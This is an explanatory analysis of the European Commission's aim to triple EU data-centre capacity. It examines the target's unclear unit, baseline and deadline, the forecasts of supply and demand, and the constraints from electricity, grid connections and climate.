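# The EU target to triple data-centre capacity

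## What the Commission promised, and by when

The European Commission, the EU's executive, aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It set this target in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a policy paper published on 9 April 2025 on how Europe could become a leader in artificial intelligence. On 3 June 2026, it proposed a law for reaching the target, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, still have to agree on a text.

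Checking whether data-centre capacity has tripled requires knowing what to measure, the starting point and the deadline. The Commission has been less clear about each of these than one would expect.

### What "capacity" means

A data centre is a building, or group of buildings, that houses servers and the networking, cooling and power equipment that keeps them running. Servers are computers that store and process data, usually for users somewhere else. Some companies run a data centre for their own use only. In a colocation data centre, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers install their own machines. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell computing over the internet. They build their own sites and also rent a lot of colocation space. AI needs data centres because training and running large models takes intensive,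 centralised computing, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

The industry usually measures the size of a data centre by its power. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the staff document with the evidence behind the proposed Act, explains that both the servers and their cooling depend on how much power is available. Floor area is a poor guide because a cabinet of AI chips can draw many times as much power as a cabinet of ordinary servers. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

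Installed capacity here means the power that the computing equipment is built to draw, which engineers call the IT load. It excludes cooling and other overheads, which are usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A data centre with 100 MW of installed capacity and a PUE of 1.2 draws about 120 MW from the grid at full load. A total compiled from grid connections will therefore be higher than a total of IT load for the same buildings.

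Yearly electricity use depends on how hard the machines work, while installed capacity does not. If that 100 MW data centre ran at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 1.05 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). At an average load of 60%, it would use about 0.63 terawatt-hours.

Installed capacity also doesn't measure how much computing gets done. Computing is typically measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and newer chips do more of them per watt. Suppose, for example, that the chips of 2030 do twice as many per watt as those of 2025. If Europe ran only the new chips, it could do six times the computing with three times the gigawatts, or triple its computing with only one and a half times the gigawatts.

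### The wording and the reasons

The target appears in one sentence of the Action Plan. The Commission wrote that the future Act would tackle slow permits and scarce sites and energy with a view to "at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity", and doing so "within the next five to seven years". The same sentence adds a second aim, that capacity should meet the needs of European businesses and public administrations by 2035.

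The phrase "with a view to" expresses an aim, so missing the target would break no rule. The wording also covers every kind of data centre. The Commission wrote of both AI and general computing needs, although the headline of Computer Weekly's *EU sets out plans to 'at least' triple its AI datacentre capacity*, which reported on a leaked draft, mentions only AI. The Commission also uses "at least" inconsistently. The phrase is missing from its *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, which opened the consultation on the Act on the same day, but appears in its online questions and answers about the plan.

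The passage that sets the target includes no calculation to support the factor of three. In 2025 the Commission gave several reasons for wanting more capacity, and it has repeated them since. For one, it cites a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, for the view that the EU needs more computing capacity of its own, above all for AI.

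Europe also trails the United States and China. The European Commission's impact assessment put the EU's share of the world's installed capacity in 2025 at 20% and the US share at 42%, although it describes the two economies as similar in size. It reports a much wider gap for 2022, with about 1 MW per 100,000 people in Europe and 12 MW in the US. The two comparisons are inconsistent. The 2022 figure implies that the US had about 40 GW, while the 2025 shares, combined with the Commission's figure of 12.4 GW for the EU, imply only about 26 GW for the US three years later. US capacity did not shrink by a third during an AI boom, so the comparisons must rest on different ways of counting. The 2025 shares are safer to use because they come from a single study.

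Commission staff estimated that supply in Europe fell short of demand by almost 3 GW in 2025. Closing that gap would require adding about a quarter of existing capacity, far less than a tripling. Being behind the US does not by itself show that Europe needs to triple its capacity either, so the case for tripling has to depend on how fast demand will grow.

The third reason, dependence on non-EU providers, fits the target least well. In the Action Plan, the European Commission complained that Europe relies on infrastructure "installed in and controlled by" other regions of the world. It had complained only about infrastructure installed elsewhere in the draft that Computer Weekly saw. A new data centre outside Madrid brings computing onto EU soil, but if an American company owns or rents it, control remains outside the EU.

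The EU could triple its data-centre capacity and remain as dependent on US providers as before, and this is the likely outcome. Three US hyperscalers already hold about 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European data-centre demand by 2028. Its staff evidently saw this problem, because they wrote a separate objective of a 30% market share for European providers by 2035.

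The Action Plan contains three tools for building computing infrastructure. AI factories are publicly backed centres built around supercomputers, where start-ups, companies and researchers can develop models. The European Commission plans at least 19, the largest with up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. There would also be up to five AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 of these processors and a mix of public and private funding. The proposed Act would make it easier for private companies to build data centres, and the Commission tied the tripling target to this tool. The factories and gigafactories mainly serve the heavy computing needed to train AI models, and Commission staff acknowledge that they do not meet the need for capacity spread more widely across the EU.

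### One target, several deadlines

The Commission has given several versions of the deadline since April 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave one to the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2026). The Commission published two more on the same day in June 2026, one in the explanatory memorandum to the proposed Act and one in the impact assessment. *EU tech chief says bloc needs to triple data centre capacity* (Sherlock, 2026) reported another version from Virkkunen in October. The table takes "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year.

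| Date | Source | Deadline as worded | What it means if read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | European Commission, Action Plan | "within the next five to seven years" | April 2030 to April 2032 |
| 23 March 2026 | Virkkunen, written answer | "by 2030" | End of 2030 |
| 3 June 2026 | European Commission, explanatory memorandum | "in the next five-to-seven years" | June 2031 to June 2033 |
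| 3 June 2026 | European Commission, impact assessment | "By 2030" | End of 2030 |
| 14 October 2026 | Sherlock, reporting Virkkunen | "within seven years" | April 2032, or October 2033 if the count starts with the report |

Taken literally, the two documents of 3 June contradict each other, because the end of 2030 was then about four years and seven months away, not five to seven years. Law firms also give different dates. Arthur Cox tells its clients that the Act aims to triple capacity by 2030, while Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) gives five to seven years and describes the tripling as something to which the Act "commits", rather than an aim.

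Most likely, the phrase was carried over from 2025 into the memorandum, including the word "next", with no intention of giving the EU another fourteen months. The impact assessment supports this reading. It describes the Action Plan's five to seven years in its opening pages and later sets 2030 as the objective, apparently as a compatible date. The two are compatible if the period began in April 2025, with 2030 as the early end of the original window and 2032, Virkkunen's seven years, as the late end. The deadline becomes 2033 only if the count restarts each time someone repeats the promise, which would keep postponing it.

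The longer-term aim is for capacity to match the EU's needs by 2035, and Commission staff call the tripling an intermediate objective. The 2035 aim has no number, and the staff concede in a footnote that nobody can predict today what level of capacity would make the EU self-sufficient. The tripling is therefore easier to test for now.

### Three times what?

The tripling target can be tested only against a starting point, and the European Commission gave neither a base year nor a figure in gigawatts when it announced the target. The call for evidence, the questions and answers and the 2026 memorandum do not provide a starting point either. The Digital Decade Policy Programme, the EU law that sets digital targets for 2030, includes a target for edge nodes (small computing sites close to their users) but none for data centres, a gap the Commission points out in the memorandum.

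The one exception is in a table of indicators for monitoring the Act, near the end of the impact assessment. There the European Commission wrote the objective as "+200% EU computing capacity vs 2025", which is a tripling, with 2030 as the date. The first indicator listed beside it is installed capacity in megawatts of IT load, which the same document estimates at 12.4 GW for 2025, the figure already mentioned. If the objective is measured by that indicator, the target is about 37.2 GW by 2030.

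The staff working document accompanies a proposal and does not bind the Commission, and it says the numbers around its targets should be treated as indicative ranges. Alongside the tripling, it sets a further threshold of at least 25% of world capacity, which is noticeably easier to meet. It uses a Goldman Sachs forecast of about 122 GW worldwide in 2030. A quarter of that is roughly 30 GW, well short of three times the 2025 estimate, so the EU could reach the 25% threshold without tripling its capacity.

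Commission staff also foresee, among the indicators, "shifting to a measurement by FLOPs as opposed to MW". There are good arguments for this, since users want computing rather than electrical capacity. But if the Commission changed the unit and still aimed to triple capacity, better chips would account for much of the increase, and it could announce success after far less construction than the 2025 wording suggests.

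The choice of base year also matters, though less obviously. European capacity grows every year, so a later base year means a higher target. Commission staff expect capacity to grow 12% a year without any new policy. At that rate, moving the base year from 2025 to 2026 raises the capacity the EU must reach by 12%. In 2032, someone free to choose the base year, unit and deadline could probably find one combination that shows the target was met and another that shows it was missed.

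It is fairest to judge the Commission by its most specific statements. By those, installed capacity, measured in IT load, should reach three times its 2025 level by the end of 2030, the date Commission staff chose, or by April 2032, the latest date the original promise allows.

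## Choosing a starting figure and working out the growth required

### What the starting figures count

The figure of 12.4 GW for 2025 comes from the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which the Commission ordered in 2024 from six organisations led by the consultancy Technopolis. Commission staff used its results in the impact assessment. The study itself came out in August 2026, two months after the proposed Act.

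The researchers had to build their own count because, according to the European Commission, no regulator or energy planner keeps a consistent EU-wide record of how much IT load is in service at each site. They started with Data Center Map, a directory of data centres, and added sites found through a survey and any publicly known hyperscaler sites. Hyperscalers hold about 40% of the total capacity, and colocation, telecoms and other cloud operators hold the rest. Only about 12% of the capacity has the power supply and cooling that dense AI equipment needs.

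The 12.4 GW count leaves out data centres that companies run for their own use, a category that the European Commission says includes most dedicated supercomputing sites. Some of the computing that the EU helps pay for, such as the AI factories' supercomputers, may therefore never enter this series. Adding public-sector capacity raises the total to 13.9 GW, so if a later count included public sites, 1.5 GW of the apparent growth would come from the wider coverage rather than new capacity.

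Some sources, including Jones Day's note on the June 2026 package, instead give roughly 10 GW rising to around 35 GW by 2030. Those figures appear in the European Commission's 2025 draft of its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector*, which dates the 10 GW to 2024 and credits both numbers to a 2024 article by the consultancy McKinsey. The final version (2026), which the Commission adopted in June, replaced them with about 12 GW in 2025 and around 28 GW in 2030, citing the Technopolis study.

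Industry reports cited by the European Commission show capacity rising from 9 GW in the early 2020s to above 11 GW in 2024. Some cover Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and "Europe" in this market usually includes the UK, which has one of the continent's main hubs in London. The reports can serve as a rough check on the Technopolis count, but not as a base for an EU target.

| Starting figure | What it covers | Three times that figure | Added per year over five years | Added per year over seven years |
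|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW (2024) | McKinsey figure in the draft roadmap, coverage not stated | 30 GW | 4.0 GW | 2.9 GW |
| 11 GW (2024) | Industry reports, often with the UK or a wider region | 33 GW | 4.4 GW | 3.1 GW |
| 12.4 GW (2025) | Commercial and known hyperscaler sites in the EU | 37.2 GW | 5.0 GW | 3.5 GW |
| 13.9 GW (2025) | The same, plus public-sector sites | 41.7 GW | 5.6 GW | 4.0 GW |

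The target differs by nearly 12 GW between the lowest and highest starting figures, which is almost as much capacity as the EU has now. Switching from one count to another midway would be worse. The impact assessment gives about 1 MW per 100,000 people in Europe in 2022 and 2.75 MW per 100,000 in the EU in 2025. Treating those figures as one series would imply that capacity nearly tripled in three years, before the Commission made its proposal.

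The 12.4 GW figure is the best available starting point because it covers only the EU, its method is public, and Commission staff tied their monitoring indicator to it. It is a valid starting point only if whoever checks the target in 2030 or 2032 counts the same kinds of sites.

### The growth a tripling requires

The starting figure affects how many gigawatts must be added, but not the rate of growth required. Tripling in five years takes growth of 24.6% a year (1.246⁵ ≈ 3), and tripling in seven years takes 17.0%. The seven-year rate slightly understates the growth needed. If the 12.4 GW figure describes the end of 2025, there are only about six and a quarter years from then until April 2032, the latest date under the Commission's original promise, and the required rate is 19%.

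To triple data-centre capacity by 2030, the entire EU would have to grow at about 25% a year for five years. Northern Virginia, which the Technopolis researchers used as their model of a leading market, grew at that rate from 2014 to 2021. By comparison, the European Commission puts growth across Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 13.8% a year from 2018 to 2024. Between 2018 and 2023, capacity grew 17% a year in the five largest European hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) and 23% a year in secondary European markets.

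The average data centre in the Technopolis data has 13 MW of installed capacity. Adding 5 GW a year would therefore take about 385 data centres of that size annually, or slightly more than one a day. Commission staff expect that, without new policy, operators will open 205 in 2026 and 278 in 2030. Large projects make the number of buildings somewhat ambiguous, since developers often build a 200 MW campus as a cluster of units of 10 to 20 MW each.

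### What the forecast shows without new policy

Commission staff used the central scenario of the Technopolis study as their no-new-policy forecast. In that scenario, capacity rises from 12.4 GW in 2025 to 28.1 GW in 2030, 34.0 GW in 2032 and 42.5 GW in 2036. It passes the 37.2 GW mark during 2034, rising from 36.4 GW in 2033 to 38.6 GW in 2034.

On this forecast, the EU would triple its capacity without new measures, but two to four years late. To meet the 2030 date, the Act and other measures would have to bring forward about 9 GW. For April 2032, the shortfall is between 3 and 6 GW, depending on which point in the year the annual figures refer to. If the starting figure were 10 GW, however, the target would be 30 GW, and the same forecast passes that level in 2031, within the Commission's window and with no new law.

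The forecast's growth averages 12% a year, but it slows from almost 22% in 2026 to about 16% in 2030 and only 5% in 2036. Applying 12% evenly would give about 22 GW in 2030, which is 6 GW below the forecast. The fast early growth also makes the choice of base year more important than the average suggests, because moving it from 2025 to 2026 would raise the target by more than a fifth, to about 45 GW.

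The Technopolis study also includes a low and a high scenario. In the low one, power shortages and slow permits hold capacity to 24 GW in 2030 and 31 GW in 2036, so the EU fails to triple it even by then. The high scenario assumes coordinated government support and enough grid investment to remove electricity as a constraint. Capacity then reaches 33 GW in 2030, about 4 GW short of tripling, passes that mark in 2031 or 2032, and reaches about 60 GW in 2036.

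The central scenario's reliability depends on the researchers' assumptions, because they had no measured trend to extend. Data Center Map gives a launch year for only about a third of its sites. For the near term they used known projects, assuming that every site under construction would be running by 2026 and spreading the capacity of planned sites evenly over 2026 to 2030. They then adjusted the later years for the maturity of each market and capped data-centre capacity at 20% of power generation in each region.

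The result is probably too high for 2030. The method as described has no discount for projects that are delayed or downsized, yet the European Commission expects 25 to 30% of announced projects to be significantly delayed or downsized if nothing changes. If that share of the growth forecast for 2025 to 2030 failed to arrive on time, capacity in 2030 would be about 24 GW. That assumption is harsh, because a delayed project may still open before 2030 and a downsized one still adds some capacity.

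The researchers surveyed 100 companies with 280 data centres by telephone, and the operators' average answer implied that they expect growth of about 13% a year. Over five years, that rate leads to about 23 GW in 2030, which is 5 GW below the central scenario and slightly below even the low one. The survey result is therefore inconsistent with the central scenario's growth of 17.7% a year up to 2030, although staff describe the two as consistent.

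Outside forecasts for the next year or two are lower still. In 2024 the property firm Savills forecast about 13.1 GW of European capacity by 2027. The European Commission calls such estimates "slightly less ambitious" than its own, but its forecast for 2027 is 17.9 GW. That is more than a third higher, even though the Commission's figure probably excludes the UK and Savills's includes it.

Recent construction gives little support to the central scenario either. The European Commission reports that customers in Europe, again typically including the UK, were expected to take up a record 854 MW of new capacity in 2025, more than the market added. That figure probably covers only rented space, and perhaps only the larger markets. Still, in the central scenario colocation, cloud and telecoms operators in the EU add 1.6 GW in 2026, excluding sites that hyperscalers build for themselves.

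The case for a higher forecast is that AI investment has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) puts hyperscalers' capital spending at close to $750 billion in 2026 and projects that world capacity will rise from roughly 90 GW in 2025 to nearly 350 GW by 2035. That is an average of 14.5% a year, which would triple capacity in about eight years. Commission staff use a Goldman Sachs forecast of 16% annual growth in world capacity to 2030, a rate that would triple it in a little over seven years. On either forecast, EU capacity would have to grow faster than world capacity to meet the EU's target, even with the later deadline.

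The two world totals also show how loosely capacity is counted. The EU's 12.4 GW is 14% of Roland Berger's world total of 90 GW, but Commission staff put the EU's share at 20%. Roland Berger must be counting more kinds of sites, or counting their power differently, so its growth rate is more useful here than its total.

McKinsey's figure of 35 GW for 2030 is probably a forecast of demand. In the impact assessment, the European Commission cites the same number as an estimate of how much data-centre capacity European customers will want in 2030, whereas the draft roadmap presented it as the amount that would exist. If capacity did grow from McKinsey's 10 GW in 2024 to 35 GW in 2030, it would grow by 23% a year and triple in a little over five years, which would meet the target on time without the Act.

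Without new policy, a range of 24 to 28 GW for 2030 seems safer than treating 28 GW as the midpoint. That would roughly double capacity. Faster AI investment could push the total higher, but reaching 37 GW by 2030 would require overcoming the delays that already hold back announced projects.

### How large the shortage is

Demand forecasts come closest to justifying the factor of three. The Technopolis researchers put demand at 15.3 GW in 2025, almost 3 GW more than capacity, and at about 37 GW in 2030 in their central scenario. If that is right, tripling capacity to 37.2 GW by 2030 would almost exactly meet demand. Tripling it by 2032 would leave a shortage, because demand would have grown further by then.

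| Scenario | Supply in 2030 | Demand in 2030 | Supply in 2036 | Demand in 2036 | Gap in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 GW | 31 GW | 31 GW | 43 GW | 12 GW |
| Central | 28 GW | 37 GW | 42.5 GW | 61.5 GW | 19 GW |
| High | 33 GW | nearly 40 GW | 60 GW | 83 GW | 23 GW |

For 2030, the central figures leave a gap between demand and supply of about 9 GW, and the low figures leave about 7 GW. In the high scenario, the European Commission gives a gap of more than 13 GW, but subtracting its supply figure from its demand figure leaves about 7 GW, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

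The researchers estimated demand by projecting companies' IT budgets as a share of turnover, and then the share of those budgets spent on data centres. In the central scenario, IT spending rises to 3.7% of turnover by 2032, and data-centre spending grows by 14% a year until 2030, the same rate as between 2021 and 2025. In the low scenario, IT spending stays at about 3.1% of turnover and data-centre spending grows by about 8% a year. In the high scenario, IT spending reaches 4.1% of turnover by 2033.

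This method is reasonable for projecting a market but weak for measuring a shortage. The description of the scenarios gives no rate for converting euros of spending into megawatts, so outsiders cannot check how the gigawatt figures were produced. If that conversion made the 15.3 GW estimate for 2025 10% too high, about half of the present shortage would disappear.

A gap of 19 GW could not persist unchanged until 2036, because prices would rise as space ran short. Some customers would use less computing or rent it abroad, and higher rents would encourage more building. The gap is the difference between two projections, and a government can use it to judge how much pressure to expect, but not how many gigawatts of demand will go unmet.

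The European Commission reports that asking prices for small (100 kW) colocation leases have risen by 51% since 2022, and that only 7.4% of space in Europe's top markets is vacant, a record low. These are signs of scarcity in the main hubs, but they do not confirm that the EU as a whole is 3 GW short.

The supply and demand figures may also cover different things. The supply figure excludes data centres that companies run for themselves. The demand figure starts from companies' IT budgets, and the central scenario includes money for refitting their older systems. Some of the missing 3 GW may therefore already exist in companies' own data centres.

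## Testing the target against electricity supply

A data centre typically takes one to two years to build, but the power lines and substations that feed it take much longer, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). Electricity could therefore hold back the tripling even if customers and investors want the new capacity. Europe has to generate enough power, the grid has to carry it to each site, and operators have to be able to afford it.

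### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A data centre's yearly electricity use is its installed capacity multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, the average share of that capacity in use, and its PUE. At full load all year, the EU's 12.4 GW of computing equipment would use 108.6 TWh. With half the capacity in use on average, it would use 54.3 TWh, and a PUE of 1.36 raises the total to about 74 TWh. At the same utilisation and PUE, the tripled capacity of 37.2 GW would use about 222 TWh.

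Both assumptions are debatable. In its impact assessment, the European Commission put data centres' electricity use at 99 TWh in 2025, with a PUE of 1.29. The matching capacity is 13.9 GW, because the assessment's environmental forecasts include public-sector sites. That capacity would use 157 TWh at full load, so Commission staff must have assumed about 63% utilisation. Their forecast for 2036 (314 TWh from 46.3 GW, with a PUE of 1.23) implies the same rate.

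| Share of capacity in use | PUE | Basis for the PUE | Use at 12.4 GW | Use at 37.2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | Efficient cooling everywhere | 65 TWh | 196 TWh |
| 50% | 1.36 | Assumption used above | 74 TWh | 222 TWh |
| 63% | 1.23 | Commission forecast for 2036 | 84 TWh | 253 TWh |
| 63% | 1.29 | Commission estimate for 2025 | 88 TWh | 265 TWh |

The share of capacity in use affects total electricity use more than cooling does. Raising that share from 50% to 63% increases electricity use by 26%, while cutting the PUE from 1.36 to 1.20 reduces it by 12%.

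The lower assumptions fit the other evidence better. In its June 2026 energy roadmap, the European Commission put data centres at around 2.5% of EU electricity consumption. Commission staff put 99 TWh at roughly 3% of EU generation in 2025 and 340 TWh at around 13% in 2036, which implies an EU total between 2,600 and 3,300 TWh. At 2.5% of that total, data centres would use 65 to 83 TWh. Growth figures in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* imply that data centres in the whole of Europe used about 65 TWh in 2024.

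At 222 TWh, data centres would use 7 to 9% of the EU's electricity. The European Commission expects grids to become a binding constraint in several member states by the early 2030s, as data centres' demand passes 200 TWh. Tripling capacity by 2030 would push demand past 200 TWh by then under all but the most efficient assumptions in the table. Without new policy, demand would reach 200 TWh only slightly later, in about 2032. That is when forecast capacity reaches 33.6 GW, which would use 200 TWh a year with half the capacity in use and a PUE of 1.36.

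The 200 TWh figure is only a rough guide, because grids run out of capacity locally. Dublin's grid had no spare capacity when data centres across the whole EU were using less than half that amount.

### Generating enough

The tripling would add about 148 TWh a year to electricity demand, equivalent to the output of 17 GW of power stations running around the clock. On current policies, the IEA expects data centres to account for 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030. It also expects growth from electric heating and transport, recovering factories and air conditioning.

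A tripling would considerably raise data centres' share of growth in electricity demand. The IEA projects that data centres across Europe will use a little over 45 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If that is a tenth of all growth, other uses add about 400 TWh, and an increase of 148 TWh from data centres would be roughly a quarter of the new total growth. This estimate is rough because it combines an EU share with a figure for the whole of Europe.

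For the EU as a whole, getting power to where it is needed is harder than generating enough of it, but generation can still be the limit in a small country. Google's plan for a large data centre in Luxembourg led to a review of the country's grid planning, including a new connection to Germany, because local generation was insufficient.

### Waiting for a connection

To get a connection, a developer applies for a given amount of power to the local distribution grid company or, for a very large site, to the operator of the high-voltage transmission grid. EU rules from 2024 give the grid company three months to tell the developer how it is treating the request. The company must work out whether existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load at the busiest hours. If they can't, it must plan reinforcements, get permits and do the construction, which can take years.

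Developers need enough power for the whole site at full load, so grid operators have to plan for much more than average use. With a PUE of 1.36, 37.2 GW of computing equipment could draw about 51 GW. That is 34 GW more than today's 12.4 GW of equipment can draw, and twice the increase in average consumption. New sites also take years to fill with servers, so part of their reserved capacity sits idle while other developers wait. The European Commission reports that some large cloud providers buy land and reserve power without building anything.

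According to the same Commission assessment, a grid connection takes 3 to 5 years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain, and 7 to 10 years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Congestion has delayed some projects by up to 13 years. A developer who applies in Frankfurt in December 2026 can expect power between late 2033 and late 2036, which is too late even on the most generous reading of the Commission's deadline. The same application in Spain would bring power between late 2029 and late 2031, in time for April 2032. Developers can get power much sooner at old industrial sites that already have a connection, but many of these sites are too small for a large data centre.

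Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland together have 65% of the EU's data-centre market. If they also have 65% of its capacity and only double that capacity, the other 23 member states would have to grow from about 4.3 GW to 21 GW, nearly a fivefold increase, for the EU to triple its total. The IEA expects new hubs in Spain and Finland, and the average planned project in Spain is seven times the size of the average existing one. But developers still plan to put most of the announced capacity in the established hubs.

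### What happened in Dublin

Dublin became a data-centre hub because of its undersea cables to the United States and Ireland's low corporate tax. By 2025 data centres accounted for 22% of Irish electricity demand, according to the European Commission. The network operators had by then stopped accepting new data-centre applications in the Dublin area because they feared overloading the grid. This de facto moratorium reportedly stalled €8 billion to €10 billion of planned investment. Irish interest groups also complain of longer waits to connect new housing to the grid.

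In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, set new terms for large new data centres. Each must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that it can switch on when needed and that matches the capacity it requests. After a transition period, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with additional Irish renewable electricity. Developers can apply again, but meeting these terms raises the cost of building in Ireland.

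Ireland could hardly triple its capacity. If its data centres used three times as much electricity while all other demand stayed the same, their share of the country's electricity demand would rise from 22% to about 46%. Amsterdam has had similar trouble, and local authorities in the surrounding province have imposed several moratoria on new data centres, the latest in 2023.

### What the electricity costs

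Electricity makes up 40 to 50% of a data centre's operating costs. The table applies the industrial prices in the European Commission's impact assessment to a 100 MW data centre with half its capacity in use and a PUE of 1.36. Such a data centre would use about 596 million kWh a year.

| Place | Industrial price per kWh, 2025 | Yearly bill at that price |
|---|---|---|
| United States | €0.090 | €54 million |
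| Finland | €0.101 | €60 million |
| Sweden | €0.121 | €72 million |
| EU average | €0.190 | €113 million |
| Italy | €0.271 | €161 million |
| Germany | €0.275 | €164 million |
| Ireland | €0.296 | €176 million |

These estimates probably overstate European bills. The EU prices are for businesses that use 500 to 1,999 MWh a year, and include taxes they cannot recover. Even an average 13 MW data centre would use about 77,000 MWh a year, and customers that large usually pay less per unit. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the amounts.

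Electricity prices favour building in Finland, where power costs almost as little as in the US, but Germany and Ireland, the two most expensive countries in the table, are among Europe's largest data-centre markets. Closeness to customers and good network connections have evidently mattered more than price so far. Work that can tolerate a slight delay can move north more easily than services that need an instant response. A gigawatt in Finland counts towards the target as much as one in Frankfurt, so high average prices need not prevent a tripling, although they make the US more attractive to companies that can choose between continents.

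Data centres may also affect what other customers pay for electricity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its 2026 work on the subject, the IEA argues that new demand can require expensive power stations and grid upgrades where supply is tight, but can lower prices where there is spare supply by spreading fixed costs over more customers. There is no official estimate of how the tripling would affect household bills. The European Commission left possible effects on consumer prices out of its assessment of the options for expanding capacity, because estimating them would have required too many assumptions that it could not verify.

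### What the IEA projects

The IEA has published two projections of 70% growth for Europe's data centres between 2024 and 2030, and people cite a figure of about 70% when judging the target. In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would grow by 70%. In November 2025, in its commentary on the EU target, it projected that installed capacity would grow by "just 70%".

Only the capacity projection is directly comparable with the target, which requires growth of 200%. The projected growth of 70% over six years averages 9.2% a year. Even if the full 70% were added to the 12.4 GW for 2025, the EU would have only 21 GW in 2030, less than in the Technopolis study's low scenario. The IEA's figure is for Europe, and the EU could grow faster than its neighbours, but hardly by enough to close the 16 GW gap to the target.

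The IEA also estimates that the capacity of all projects in the pipeline is about 130% of what Europe already has. If developers completed every project, capacity would be 2.3 times its present level, still short of a tripling. From a base of 12.4 GW, that would be 28.5 GW, almost exactly the no-new-policy forecast for 2030. This is another sign that the forecast makes too little allowance for failed and late projects. Developers can still announce new projects in time for 2032, but only where the queues are short.

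The IEA's global outlook has changed little since. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, projected that data centres worldwide would use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It found that bottlenecks had made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, despite booming investment, but that there was more room for growth afterwards. If the EU used 222 TWh in 2030, it would account for 23% of the world total, up from about 15% in 2025. But Europe's share of world capacity fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024.

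### Ways around the queue

The Grids Package, a set of Commission proposals on electricity networks, would speed up permits for new lines and encourage grid companies to use digital tools to get more capacity from existing ones. It deals with the main cause of the queues, but the Commission estimates that Europe needs to invest more than €1.2 trillion in its grids between 2024 and 2040. Faster permits in 2027 or 2028 would help data centres opening in the 2030s far more than those that must open by 2030.

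Changing the order of the grid connection queue could work sooner. The Commission wants grid companies to move away from first come, first served and give more weight to how far a project has progressed, so that speculative applications no longer block serious ones. It also points developers to Capacitypedia, an online portal that shows where the grid has spare capacity. These measures don't add grid capacity, but they can free capacity that developers have reserved and aren't using.

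Flexible connections would probably help most in meeting the target by 2032. A site that needs 120 MW might get a guaranteed 80 MW now and the remaining 40 MW whenever the grid has spare capacity. When the grid is busy, the site's operator would postpone some computing or switch to batteries. The grid company can then connect the site before finishing every reinforcement. The site would still count in full towards the target, even if some of its equipment is idle on winter evenings. It is unclear how many operators will accept this, since customers pay for machines that run when they need them.

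Some developers would rather generate their own power with gas turbines. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so a site that draws 120 MW would need 156 to 204 MW of capacity. Turbines are also in short supply, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster at scale. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the US.

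On-site gas would also raise the sector's direct emissions, which now come mainly from diesel back-up generators that run for only a few days a year. A gas turbine emits more per kilowatt-hour than the average for the EU grid, and the difference will grow as the grid becomes cleaner. The European Commission expects the grid's emissions to fall from 0.25 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour to 0.16 kg by 2036. A developer that installs turbines to avoid a seven-year queue may want to run them for much longer than that.

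### The climate objections and the Commission's reply

The European Commission's own staff raise the most damaging climate objection. They forecast that, without new policy, data centres would emit about 50 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2036, roughly double what their figures imply for 2025. The Commission concluded that this path is incompatible with the EU's long-term goal of climate neutrality. It also sees a risk that data centres will crowd out other uses of electricity, such as those that replace fossil fuels in other sectors.

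Its reply is that EU rules would make the growth cleaner than a contest between national governments to attract data centres. The option closest to the proposed Act, in which member states designate areas for faster approval, would lower the average PUE in 2036 from 1.23 to 1.12, saving 9% of the electricity for a given amount of computing equipment. But Commission staff expect the same option to increase capacity by 42%, so total electricity use would be 30% higher than without it, at 408 TWh. Cumulative emissions from 2025 to 2036 would be about 80 million tonnes higher.

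Clean-energy contracts answer part of the objection because they can pay for new wind and solar farms. Technology companies signed around 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA, and data-centre companies' contracts cover the equivalent of almost half the sector's electricity consumption. But the contracts do not relieve a congested grid, and a solar farm cannot supply a data centre at night without storage.

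Water is a smaller concern at EU level. Commission staff estimate that data centres account for 0.04% of the fresh water the EU takes from nature, although a large site can strain supplies in a dry region.

Efficiency standards could reduce emissions and pressure on the grid. Lowering the PUE from 1.36 to 1.20 across 37.2 GW would save 26 TWh a year and about 6 GW of grid capacity. *EU data centers could see key energy performance standards and rating labels* (de Briant, 2026) describes a draft showing that in February 2026 the European Commission was planning minimum targets for energy and water efficiency, waste-heat reuse and renewable energy. In June the Commission adopted a more cautious roadmap, which promised a rating scheme in 2026 and the first labels in 2027, but only an assessment by 2027 of whether minimum standards are needed. Any binding standards would therefore come too late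 to affect much of the capacity that opens by 2030.

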